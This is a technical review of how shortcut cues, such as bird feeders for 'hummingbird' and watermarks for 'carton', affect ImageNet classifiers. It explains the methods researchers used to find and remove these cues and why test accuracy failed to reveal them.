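In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for shortcut cues in 232 classes. They call a feature "core" if it responds to something that is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it responds to something that tends to appear with the object, such as fingers in pictures of a Band Aid. They used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered to fool it. The features of such a "robust" network tend to respond to things that people can recognise, whereas an ordinary network also relies on patterns that people can't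 see.

The last hidden layer of this network has 2,048 features, too many to inspect for every class, so Singla and Feizi selected five per class. They averaged each feature over the training images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the feature's weight for that class, and chose the features with the highest products. For each selected feature, five Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps of the relevant pixels. The workers judged whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background, and Singla and Feizi used the majority answer.

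The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features, across 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The 232 classes included those on which several models did best and worst, so they were not a random sample. A few months later, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all thousand classes. Neuhaus and colleagues give a total of 630 spurious features in 357 classes. They credit the 2021 paper, but the number presumably comes from the extension.

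To find out whether ordinary networks use these features too, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the part of the image that a feature responds to:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is the noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, $m$ is a mask with values near 1 where the feature is active and near 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. They preferred noise to black patches because networks haven't trained on pictures with black regions. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the spurious regions as on the core regions.

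The researchers altered the water in the picture but left the drake. The test therefore shows that water helps the network recognise a drake, but not that water is a harmful cue, which would make the network answer "drake" when there is no drake.

### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for harmful cues in all thousand classes, also using a robust ResNet-50. For each class $k$, they multiplied every feature by the weight the class gives it:

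$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ sum to the score of the class, apart from the constant $b_k$. A feature with a weight near zero for that class adds almost nothing to the score, however active it is.

They then applied principal component analysis to the training images of each class. This standard method finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Let $\bar\psi_k$ be the average of $\psi_k$ over these images, and let $d(x) = \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k$ be the difference between an image and that average. The directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are then the eigenvectors of the matrix

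$$C = \sum_{s} d(x_s)\,d(x_s)^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the training images of the class. Each direction combines many features, and all directions are at right angles to each other.

Ranking features by variance makes it easier to find cues that appear in only some pictures. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for the bird's head adds 2 points to the score of every hummingbird picture, while a feature for the feeder adds 4 points to 15% of them. The head adds 2 points on average and the feeder only 0.6, so a ranking by average puts the head first. But the head's contribution never varies, so a ranking by variance puts the feeder first. Singla and Feizi ranked features by their average contribution and did not find the feeder.

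The score of the class can now be split into one contribution per component:

$$f_k(x) = m_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = t_l\,\big(v_l \cdot d(x)\big)$$

The number $m_k$ is the sum of the entries of $\bar\psi_k$ plus the constant $b_k$, and is the same for every image. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so $v_l \cdot d(x)$ measures how far the image lies from the class average in direction $v_l$. The factor $t_l$, the sum of the entries of $v_l$, converts that distance into points of the score.

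As an example with only two features, let the class average be $(3, 2)$, the constant be 0, and the directions be $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with $\psi = (4, 5)$ differs from the average by $(1, 3)$. The first component contributes $1.4 \times 2.6 = 3.64$ points and the second contributes $0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.36$. Adding the 5 points from the average gives a score of 9, the same as adding 4 and 5 directly. If the first component stands for the feeder, the feeder accounts for 3.64 of the 9 points.

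### From components to a list of cues

A component is just a list of numbers, so the researchers had to find out what it responds to. They took a uniformly grey image $g$ and changed its pixels to make the component's contribution as large as possible, while limiting the total size of the change:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\arg\max}\;\alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta)$$

For one hummingbird component, the resulting picture shows a feeder and no bird. Because the procedure starts from a grey image, it can't just strengthen something already in a photograph. The network has to be robust, since the same procedure would produce meaningless noise on an ordinary network.

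For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues made such pictures for the 128 components with the largest variance. They kept the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. High confidence for a picture that shows only a feeder already suggests that the feeder is a harmful cue.

A machine learning researcher then reviewed the ten components of each class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated picture, the five training images in which the component contributed most, and heatmaps of the pixels responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked these and rejected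 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

This is fewer than the 630 features in 357 classes from the earlier work, but the criteria were stricter. The earlier method also produced many near-duplicates. For the class "badger", three of the top five features had the same five images. For "groom", four were almost alike, yet the workers, by majority vote, labelled three of them spurious and one core. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the earlier study's network, the "groom" components were more varied and included the bride, ceiling lights and trees.

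Neither count is a complete tally of the cues ImageNet networks use. Both searches examined only a few features per class, and Singla and Feizi found more spurious features ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, so there are probably more among the lower-ranked features. Both searches also excluded class-object cues by design, so the ball from the 2022 pasting test would not appear on either list.

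### Two kinds of harm

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmful cue causes errors. In one, which they call "spurious class extension", the network predicts the class for pictures that show the cue but not the object. For example, it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". These errors need not affect test accuracy, because the test set may not contain such pictures.

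A "spurious shared feature" is a cue that appears with two classes but is more common in one of them. Jets of water, for example, appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The network associates the water with "fireboat" and misclassifies many fountains that have a jet. Because "fountain" is also an ImageNet class, these errors lower test accuracy.

The feeder causes both kinds of harm. Classifiers label empty feeders "hummingbird", and they give the same label to some photographs of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. In the training set, feeders appear only with hummingbirds, but they have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees.

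The pictures with bees are stronger evidence than the pictures of empty feeders. ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so any label for an empty feeder is wrong, and "hummingbird" could be the least bad choice. But it does have a class for bees, so a correct label is available when there is a bee in the picture.

### Photographs of the cue alone

To check their list, the researchers looked for real photographs that show the cue without the class object. They searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, and ranked the pictures by the contribution $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ of the spurious component. In a first, strict round, they looked at the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that didn't show the class object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. This left between 77 pictures per class (for "hummingbird") and 179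 (for "freight car").

These photographs avoid the main weaknesses of pasting, as they have no artificial edges and no patch covering the original subject. The class object is also absent, so its label can't be defended as a second correct answer. But a picture of a feeder usually shows a garden too, and there is no matching picture of the same garden without the feeder. Many of the pictures retrieved for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, so the cue that people named "feeder" also includes red flowers. This was partly because OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and the researchers added photographs from Flickr to make up for the shortage.

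Neuhaus and colleagues also used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add cues to existing photographs. For example, adding graffiti changed the robust network's prediction to "freight car". This allows a comparison of each photograph before and after the edit, but they used the same network to guide the generator toward images it would assign to the target class, so the edit may have changed more than the graffiti.

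The test set, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of the cues, each from a different class, with 75 photographs of each cue. A photograph was included only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the class object, and at least two of four networks (the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) predicted the class.

### Scoring a network by its ranking

A network that doesn't depend on the feeder should give "hummingbird" a higher probability for photographs of hummingbirds than for photographs of empty feeders. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how often this is the case. Let $P$ be the validation images of class $k$ and $Q$ the 75 photographs that show only the cue. Leaving ties aside, the score is

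$$\text{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{u \in P}\sum_{v \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[s_k(u) > s_k(v)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if image $u$ gets a higher probability for the class than image $v$, and 0 otherwise. With 50 validation images, each class has 3,750 comparisons. A network that always ranks the real object higher scores 1. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower score means the cue alone usually gets the higher probability. Neuhaus and colleagues then average the scores over the 100 classes.

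A network can have a high AUC and still misclassify many pictures. Suppose it gives "hummingbird" a probability of 99% for every hummingbird and 90% for every empty feeder. Its AUC is 1, yet it misclassifies every feeder. For "quill", whose cue is handwriting, a large ConvNeXt had an AUC of 0.93 but still predicted "quill" for more than 70% of the photographs without a quill. For "puck", it misclassified all 75 photographs, with an AUC of 0.69. Neuhaus and colleagues think the network never learned what a puck looks like, because the puck in ImageNet pictures is tiny or not visible, while the ice hockey players fill the frame.

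### Larger training sets

The average scores describe older networks, the newest from around the beginning of 2023, but they are still useful for comparing training sets. ImageNet-21k is the larger collection, with roughly 21,000 classes.

| Architecture | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
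| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| BEiT-L | not reported | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Swin-L | not reported | 0.898 | 0.820 |

The robust ResNet-50 had the lowest score, 0.630. For most architectures, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the score considerably, and fine-tuning on the thousand classes then lowered it again, though not by as much. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the Swin networks, however.

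One reason for the gain is that ImageNet-21k has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it can label a feeder correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned networks can predict only the usual thousand classes and still scored higher than those trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Learning to tell feeders from hummingbirds apparently also changed their features. The benefit was uneven, and for classes such as "bakery", "flagpole" and "wing", the AUC could be as low as 0.5 even after training on the larger set.

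Pretraining on web images helped less reliably. A ViT-L pretrained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web images, had an AUC of 0.912 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. But a ConvNeXt-L with the same kind of training scored 0.879, less than the 0.910 it reached with the much smaller ImageNet-21k. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 0.850, about the same as one trained on ImageNet-1k alone (0.851). More accurate networks tended to score higher, but there were many exceptions. For example, a ResNet-101 was more accurate than that ResNet-50 but scored only 0.748.

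Neuhaus and colleagues saw no clear advantage for any type of architecture. Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks and reported that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and that CLIP transformers were highly susceptible when used without fine-tuning. Both results may be right, since Neuhaus's group measured responses to photographs of the cue alone, while Singla's group worked with marked regions of ImageNet pictures.

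Later studies have used other measures. *SpurLens* reused the same 100 classes to test models that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues for each class. For "great white shark", the strongest cue was a boat, the ocean or other fish, depending on the model. The models were between 7.3 and 20.7 percentage points better at recognising the shark when that cue was prominent. These figures measure how much a cue helps a model recognise a shark that is present, so they aren't comparable with the AUC. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) tested a different set of cues and found that large ImageNet-1k transformers such as ViT-L/16 were still strongly affected.

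### How the selection of photographs affects the scores

Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph of a feeder without a bird only if at least two of the four networks misclassified it. The share of these photographs that a network misclassifies is therefore much higher than its error rate would be on ordinary pictures of feeders without birds.

The selection also makes comparisons between networks less fair, because it puts the four networks used in it at a disadvantage, especially the robust ResNet-50, which was also used to rank the candidates. A network with different weaknesses may do well because nobody selected pictures that fool it. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) reports that some of the pictures don't work on other classifiers, and that some of the hummingbird pictures were classified as "sulphur butterfly" instead. However,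 the ConvNeXt-B used in the selection scored 0.802, almost the same as the larger ConvNeXt-L, which wasn't used (0.803). The disadvantage may therefore be small, at least within a family of similar networks.

A small check on pictures that no network had selected gives a better idea of the error rate. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of feeders without hummingbirds, buildings or canals without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The robust ResNet-50 predicted the associated class for six, eight and seven of them, or 70% overall. These three cues are clearly not a product of the selection. But the check covered only 30 pictures and three of the 322 cues, and it used the weakest network in the comparison.

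### Subtracting the cue from the score

Since the researchers can split a class score into components, they can also remove the spurious ones. They call this SpuFix:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

$S_k$ is the set of spurious components of class $k$. In the two-feature example, SpuFix subtracts the feeder's 3.64 points, lowering the score from 9 to 5.36. If the feeder component were negative, the score would stay the same, because only positive contributions raise the class score. An image of a hummingbird at a feeder also loses those points but keeps the points for the bird.

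For the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763, while test accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes, rising from 0.279 to 0.819 for "flagpole". Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of the lost accuracy a good sign. In classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object is often missing from the cropped test image, so the network's correct answers had depended on the cue.

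This result is somewhat circular, because the same components determined both what SpuFix subtracts and which photographs entered the test set. On the 30 unselected pictures, which are a more independent test, SpuFix reduced wrong predictions of the associated class from 21 to seven.

SpuFix also works on other networks without new labels or retraining. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the other network's weighted features that rises and falls most closely with that component across the class's training images, then subtracts that direction's positive contributions. The gains were much smaller than for the robust network, probably because other networks represent the feeder somewhat differently, so the matched direction captures only part of the cue. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k went from 0.850 to 0.859, and the best ImageNet-1k network, a VOLO-D5, from 0.882 to 0.907.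 Their test accuracy hardly changed.

### The carton watermark

The watermark that pushes networks toward "carton" may also explain why a ResNet-50 did badly on pictures of cartons. It recognised only 48% of the cartons in the validation set, compared with an overall accuracy of 76%. Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported this in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*. They found that the watermark in the training pictures runs across the middle in Chinese characters and names a carton factory or a contact person. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark.

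A class can have low accuracy for many reasons, so Li and colleagues tested the watermark's effect by adding one to images. Their test set, ImageNet-W, is the ordinary validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times across the centre of each image, in six half-transparent white characters. With the watermark, the ResNet-50 recognised 44 of the 50 cartons instead of 24, an increase of 40 percentage points. Its accuracy across all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

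| Network and training data | Loss of overall accuracy (points) | Rise in the average probability of "carton" over all images (points) | Gain in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1k | 6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, original CLIP data | 4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 4.9 | 0.03 | 12 |

The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56, so many of the new errors must involve other classes. The watermark probably makes the main object harder to recognise, because it runs across the middle of the picture, where that object usually is.

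Watermarks with other text help to separate these effects. With the first twelve letters of the alphabet, the ResNet-50 lost 5.5 points of overall accuracy but gained only 4 points on cartons, or two pictures. Korean characters added 34 points on cartons, and simpler Chinese characters added 22. The gain was largest for the text that looked most like the watermarks in the training set, as expected if the network had learned that pattern. The control is imperfect because the scripts cover different numbers of pixels.

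The CLIP models in the table were not trained on ImageNet's labels and classified each image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Li and colleagues conclude that even these models rely on the watermark, and they found carton pictures with similar watermarks in LAION. The evidence is weaker than for the ResNet-50. A gain of 12 points amounts to six pictures, and across all images the probability of "carton" barely changed. The watermark seems to help CLIP a little when a picture contains a carton, but it doesn't make CLIP more likely to label other pictures "carton". On cartons, the average probability of the right answer rose by 13.76 points for the model trained on LAION-400M and by only 1.75 for the model trained on the original data.

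### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

The paper's title refers to Whac-A-Mole, a game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, because suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier rely more on another. Li and colleagues showed this most clearly with UrbanCars, a dataset they assembled from cut-out photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training set, 95% of the cars appear against a matching background, and 95% have a matching object next to them, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country cars.

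One common remedy is to discard training pictures until a cue appears equally often in both classes. The table shows averages over six runs. A drop is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when only that cue fails to match the car.

| Cues balanced in training | Accuracy with the usual mix of cues (%) | Drop with a mismatched background | Drop with a mismatched object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
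| Background | 92.6 | none | 36.4 |
| Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | none |
| Both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

After the objects are balanced, the background still predicts the label 95% of the time, so relying on it still improves the network's training accuracy. Balancing one cue also cuts the training set from 8,000 pictures to about 800, and balancing both cuts it to about 80, which probably explains the low accuracy in the last row. Some of the increased reliance on the background may come from this loss of data.

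The evidence from ImageNet itself is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, to make texture less useful. The loss of accuracy on repainted test images fell from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark's effect on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three of the 50 carton pictures. The watermark's effect also rose after training with swapped backgrounds. A plausible reason is that both methods change the rest of the picture but leave the watermark readable.

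Their own method trains four last layers on the same features: one with ordinary pictures, one with repainted pictures, one with swapped backgrounds and one with random watermarks. Another small classifier estimates which of these kinds the input picture is and weights the four outputs accordingly. This reduced the effect of the watermark on cartons from 30 to 10 points, and reliance on texture and background also fell. The method needs a separate way of altering the training pictures for each type of cue, so it can't protect against a cue nobody has found yet.

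## Why test accuracy did not reveal the cues

Neuhaus and colleagues showed that a network can label a picture of a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in it. By then, ImageNet's thousand classes had been fixed for ten years, and throughout that time researchers had reported their networks' accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. A network can do well on those images and still have this fault, partly because of how the organisers collected them.

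### One procedure for both sets

Russakovsky and colleagues took the training images from the existing ImageNet collection. They later gathered more images using the same strategy and divided them at random into the validation and test sets. For each class, they entered WordNet's synonyms into several image search engines. A search engine typically returns at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they added queries that included words from parent concepts, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

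Crowd workers then checked the images. For each class, at least ten workers voted on every image in an initial sample, and the organisers used these votes to decide how much agreement that class required. Burmese cats, for example, needed more votes than cats in general. Workers voted on each remaining image until it reached the required confidence. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the workers saw no alternatives to the label they were checking.

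This procedure does not filter out cues. If many hummingbird photographs on the web show a feeder, many training and validation images will show one too. About 15% of the training images do. At that rate, seven or eight of the 50 validation images would also show a feeder, and a network that treats the feeder as evidence of a hummingbird is more likely to classify those images correctly, which raises its test score.

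An older dataset, PASCAL VOC, has a clear example. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), Lapuschkin and colleagues found that about a fifth of its horse pictures had a watermark in the lower left corner, and that a classifier failed on these pictures once the watermark was removed. They called this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) notes that the watermark occurs in the training, validation and test images. A classifier that relied on it could therefore still score well on an ordinary test.

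### How little a rare cue costs

Suppose a cue appears in 0.2% of the 50,000 validation images, all outside its own class. That makes 100 images. If the cue turns every one of them from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 100/50,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The real loss would be smaller. A network with 76% accuracy would probably have misclassified about 24 of the 100 anyway, which leaves 76 new errors. If the cue also helps with five images of its own class, the net change is

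$$\frac{5 - 76}{50{,}000} \approx -0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

For comparison, the standard error of a 76% accuracy on 50,000 images is about 0.19 points, though it matters less when two networks are tested on the same images. But known flaws in the dataset also have larger effects. Kisel and colleagues confirmed that 797 validation images each have an exact copy in the training set under a different label. Removing all exact duplicates from the validation set raised accuracy by 0.7 points for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and by 1.0 for EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet.

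Even a larger loss of accuracy could be hard to notice. Detecting that a cue lowers accuracy requires a similar network that doesn't use it, but networks trained on the same photographs are likely to learn the same cues. The loss is then just part of their overall error rate.

Small losses in accuracy could add up across hundreds of cues, but there is little sign of this on the validation set. When Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the cues they had found from the class scores of their robust network, its accuracy fell slightly, so the cues had apparently been helping on balance.

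Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) showed more directly in *Mark My Words* that accuracy can stay the same while reliance on a cue changes. They used fixed-feature fine-tuning to adapt an ImageNet network to Caltech-256, a smaller set of object photographs. They then repeated this without the features that responded most strongly to Chinese watermarks. Leaving out up to 10% of the features had no significant effect on accuracy but greatly reduced the new classes' sensitivity to watermarks.

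### Pictures that fit no class

A photograph of an empty feeder would expose the hummingbird cue. But the validation set included a photograph only if workers confirmed that it showed an object of its intended class, and ImageNet-1k has no class for feeders. A photograph of an empty feeder could therefore be included only by mistake, or because it also showed an object from one of the thousand classes.

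The validation set does contain mistakes. Volkov and colleagues found no object from any ImageNet class in 1,886 of its images, or 3.8%. The same group's earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), reported a share of about 5% for the 625 classes it relabelled. These pictures still have labels, and an ImageNet label typically comes from the search query that found the image. If a search for hummingbirds returned an empty feeder and the workers let it through, the test would count "hummingbird" as the correct answer. A classifier that used the feeder as a cue would then be scored as correct on a picture that should have exposed the problem. It is not known how many of the 1,886 pictures are like this.

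### One error at a time

The validation set includes some correctly labeled pictures that reveal a shortcut cue, such as fountains that a network calls "fireboat" because of the jet of water. Such an error seems like an understandable mix-up when viewed on its own.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, studied which errors remain when a network is given the best crop of each picture. They made 324 versions of every validation image, using 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted the image as correct if the network classified any version correctly. One vision transformer's accuracy rose from 82.59% to 98.91%. The criterion is generous, since random guessing would reach 32.4%, but the result suggests that many errors depend on framing. This is compatible with a cue causing the error, because a tighter crop may cut the cue out of the picture.

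None of the ImageNet-trained networks got the last 0.39% of images right in any version. The researchers sorted these into images with too little information, rare forms or poses, illusions, and scenes with many objects. These categories are sensible for describing a difficult picture, but they don't link a cue to the class it favours.

An error may also come from a wrong label. Taesiri and colleagues used the crops to build a benchmark of difficult images from several datasets, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the benchmark's images have wrong labels, depending on the method. Someone reviewing a network's failures therefore has a good reason to dismiss many of them as labeling errors.

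Grouping the errors by predicted class makes a cue easier to detect. Suppose the 76 new errors from the example above all come from different true classes. In a table of true classes against predicted classes, they are spread over 76 of the million cells, among about 12,000 other errors. Adding up the predictions for each class would show that one class had 76 more than the usual 50 or so, which should raise suspicion. But the count identifies only the class, so someone still has to look at those pictures together and notice what they share. A cue that causes five errors wouldn't stand out even in the totals.

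### Too many images, and the limits of heatmaps

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, call searching datasets of this size by hand "hopeless". At one second per image, viewing the 1,281,167 training images would take 356 hours, or about nine working weeks. That is feasible, so time can't be the only obstacle. Someone looking through the hummingbird images would see plenty of feeders and probably not find them suspicious. The photographs also don't show which of their contents a network uses.

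Heatmaps are meant to answer that last question by marking the pixels that contributed to a prediction. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. In its simplest form, unit $k$ passes its share $R_k$ to each unit $j$ in the layer below in proportion to what $j$ contributed:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

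Here $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the heatmap divides the class score among the pixels.

Suppose the score for "carton" is 6, with 4 points from a watermark and 2 from the box. The heatmap is brightest on the watermark, but it doesn't show whether the watermark would be enough by itself. That depends on the scores of the other classes, which don't change the heatmap. The watermark is enough if the highest of those scores is 3, but not if it is 5. If the highest is 1, either the watermark or the box is enough, so the network would have been right without the watermark.

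In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), a heatmap for ImageNet's "safe" class highlighted a band across the middle of a picture, where there was a watermark. The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant filters that responded to the watermark, one after another. The filters helped the network recognise the safe but weren't decisive.

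Anders and colleagues also object that each heatmap explains only one prediction, so finding a pattern across thousands of them depends on the patience and sharp eyes of whoever looks at them. Other methods measure how a network responds to a concept in general, but the researcher has to name the concept first. Neuhaus and colleagues also say heatmap methods have a mixed record of finding spurious features. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Anders and colleagues scaled up to ImageNet, partly automates the comparison of large sets of heatmaps so that people can inspect groups of similar ones.

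### The carton class, where the score did fall

The carton watermark offers a good check on this explanation, because it is common in training but absent from validation. If shared cues raise the test score, the score should be lower for a class whose cue is missing from the test images, and the ResNet-50 did recognise only 48% of the cartons.

It's not clear why two sets collected in the same way differ like this. Kisel and colleagues report that the organisers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, and search results may have changed in between. The Chinese-language queries might explain how factory watermarks got into the training set.

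The low score didn't lead anyone to the watermark for years. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier work used Spectral Relevance Analysis to find that a standard network relied on the watermark, and Bykov and colleagues credit Anders's group with the finding. The discovery came seven or eight years after the organisers fixed the classes, and the paper that connected the watermark with the low score came later.

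One reason is that a low class score can have many causes. OpenCLIP also scored 48% on "canoe", but that was because every validation image in that class shows a kayak. When Kisel and colleagues gave the model the name "kayak" instead, it got all 50 right. The overall score also gave little reason to investigate, since raising "carton" from 48% to the network's average of 76% would add only 14 correct images, or 0.03 points of total accuracy. Inspecting the misclassified cartons would not have helped, because the watermark is only in the training images.

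Finding one affected class also didn't immediately reveal the others. Bykov and colleagues added random seven-character strings to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each class score in 20 pretrained networks separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. Chinese characters affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, an older network, up to 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive to them. With Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, the most sensitive classes were those that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". The test shows that the scores changed, but not how often the predicted class did.

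### Audits from 2024 to 2026

When the organisers checked their labels, they estimated that 0.3% were wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 6% for the validation set, and Volkov and colleagues estimated about 12%. The organisers had checked test images, but they split the test and validation images at random, so the difference must come mainly from how people judged the labels. Volkov's annotators studied the classes in related groups, consulted reference works and could choose any label.

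The label errors are spread very unevenly across classes. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues found that 68% of the validation labels for "mink" were correct, 44% for "weasel", 32% for "polecat" and 2% for "black-footed ferret". Most of the images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed domestic ferrets. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set, so a network could do well on this class by recognising that building.

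Volkov and colleagues also found evidence that networks learn the dataset's mistakes. With corrected labels, the accuracy of three large language models that accept images rose by 5 to 6 points. EVA-02, the most accurate ImageNet-trained network they tested, gained only 0.05 points. Their results imply that it gave the original, wrong label for at least a third of the 4,150 images that show an ImageNet object but not the labeled one. Some of these mistakes are easy to make, such as confusing two similar snakes. Still, learning a dataset's patterns, including its errors, raises a network's test accuracy as long as the test set has the same patterns.

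Automated checks can have the same weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, tested a method that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. The method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the consistent errors and assigned them high probability. The manual review took seven people about two years. The paper recommends starting with how a dataset was assembled, since each kind of source has typical defects that an auditor can anticipate. Much of this work remains to be done for ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set, although the networks learn their cues from the training set, and did not examine where the images came from.

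## Generated images and automated searches for cues, 2023 to 2026

To test a cue like the tennis ball by hand, someone has to think of the cue and put it into pictures. Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate both steps with other neural networks that write captions, outline objects or generate images. This lets them check many more cues, but these networks also learned from photographs, so their own mistakes and associations can end up in the results.

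### Keywords from captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, start from a classifier's errors. Their method, Bias-to-Text, needs a classifier and a set of labelled images. For each class, a captioning model describes every misclassified image in a sentence, and a keyword program picks out up to 20 common words or phrases. CLIP then measures whether a keyword $a$ fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones:

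$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity between CLIP's representations of the keyword and the images. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, "bird" scores close to zero in the waterbird class because it fits both groups equally well. "Bamboo forest" scores 3.61, which shows that the classifier fails on waterbirds photographed on land.

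The researchers also applied the method to ImageNet's training images, using a CLIP network as the classifier. The network recognised 30.0% of the ant images, but only 20.9% of those with the keyword "flower", and it tended to mislabel ants on flowers as bees. The drop was larger for the gymnastics class "horizontal bar", where accuracy fell from 70.8% overall to 9.5% for images with the keyword "playground", as the network confused these bars with swings.

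To check the scores, Kim and colleagues compared them with the classifier's accuracy on the waterbird images that matched each keyword, and found a correlation of −0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because CLIP similarity determined both the score and which images matched. In the ant example, CLIP was also the classifier being tested. Nobody removed the flowers from the pictures, so the ants on flowers may have been harder to recognise for another reason, such as being small.

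A keyword can also point to a wrong label. "Bee" came up for misclassified images in the class "fly", and some of these showed bees. It also came up for ants, possibly because the captioning model made the same mistake as the classifier. On chest X-rays the captions were useless, and one mentioned a "broken nose". The method can't find a cue, such as the empty bird feeder, if the dataset contains no errors caused by it.

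### Textures without objects

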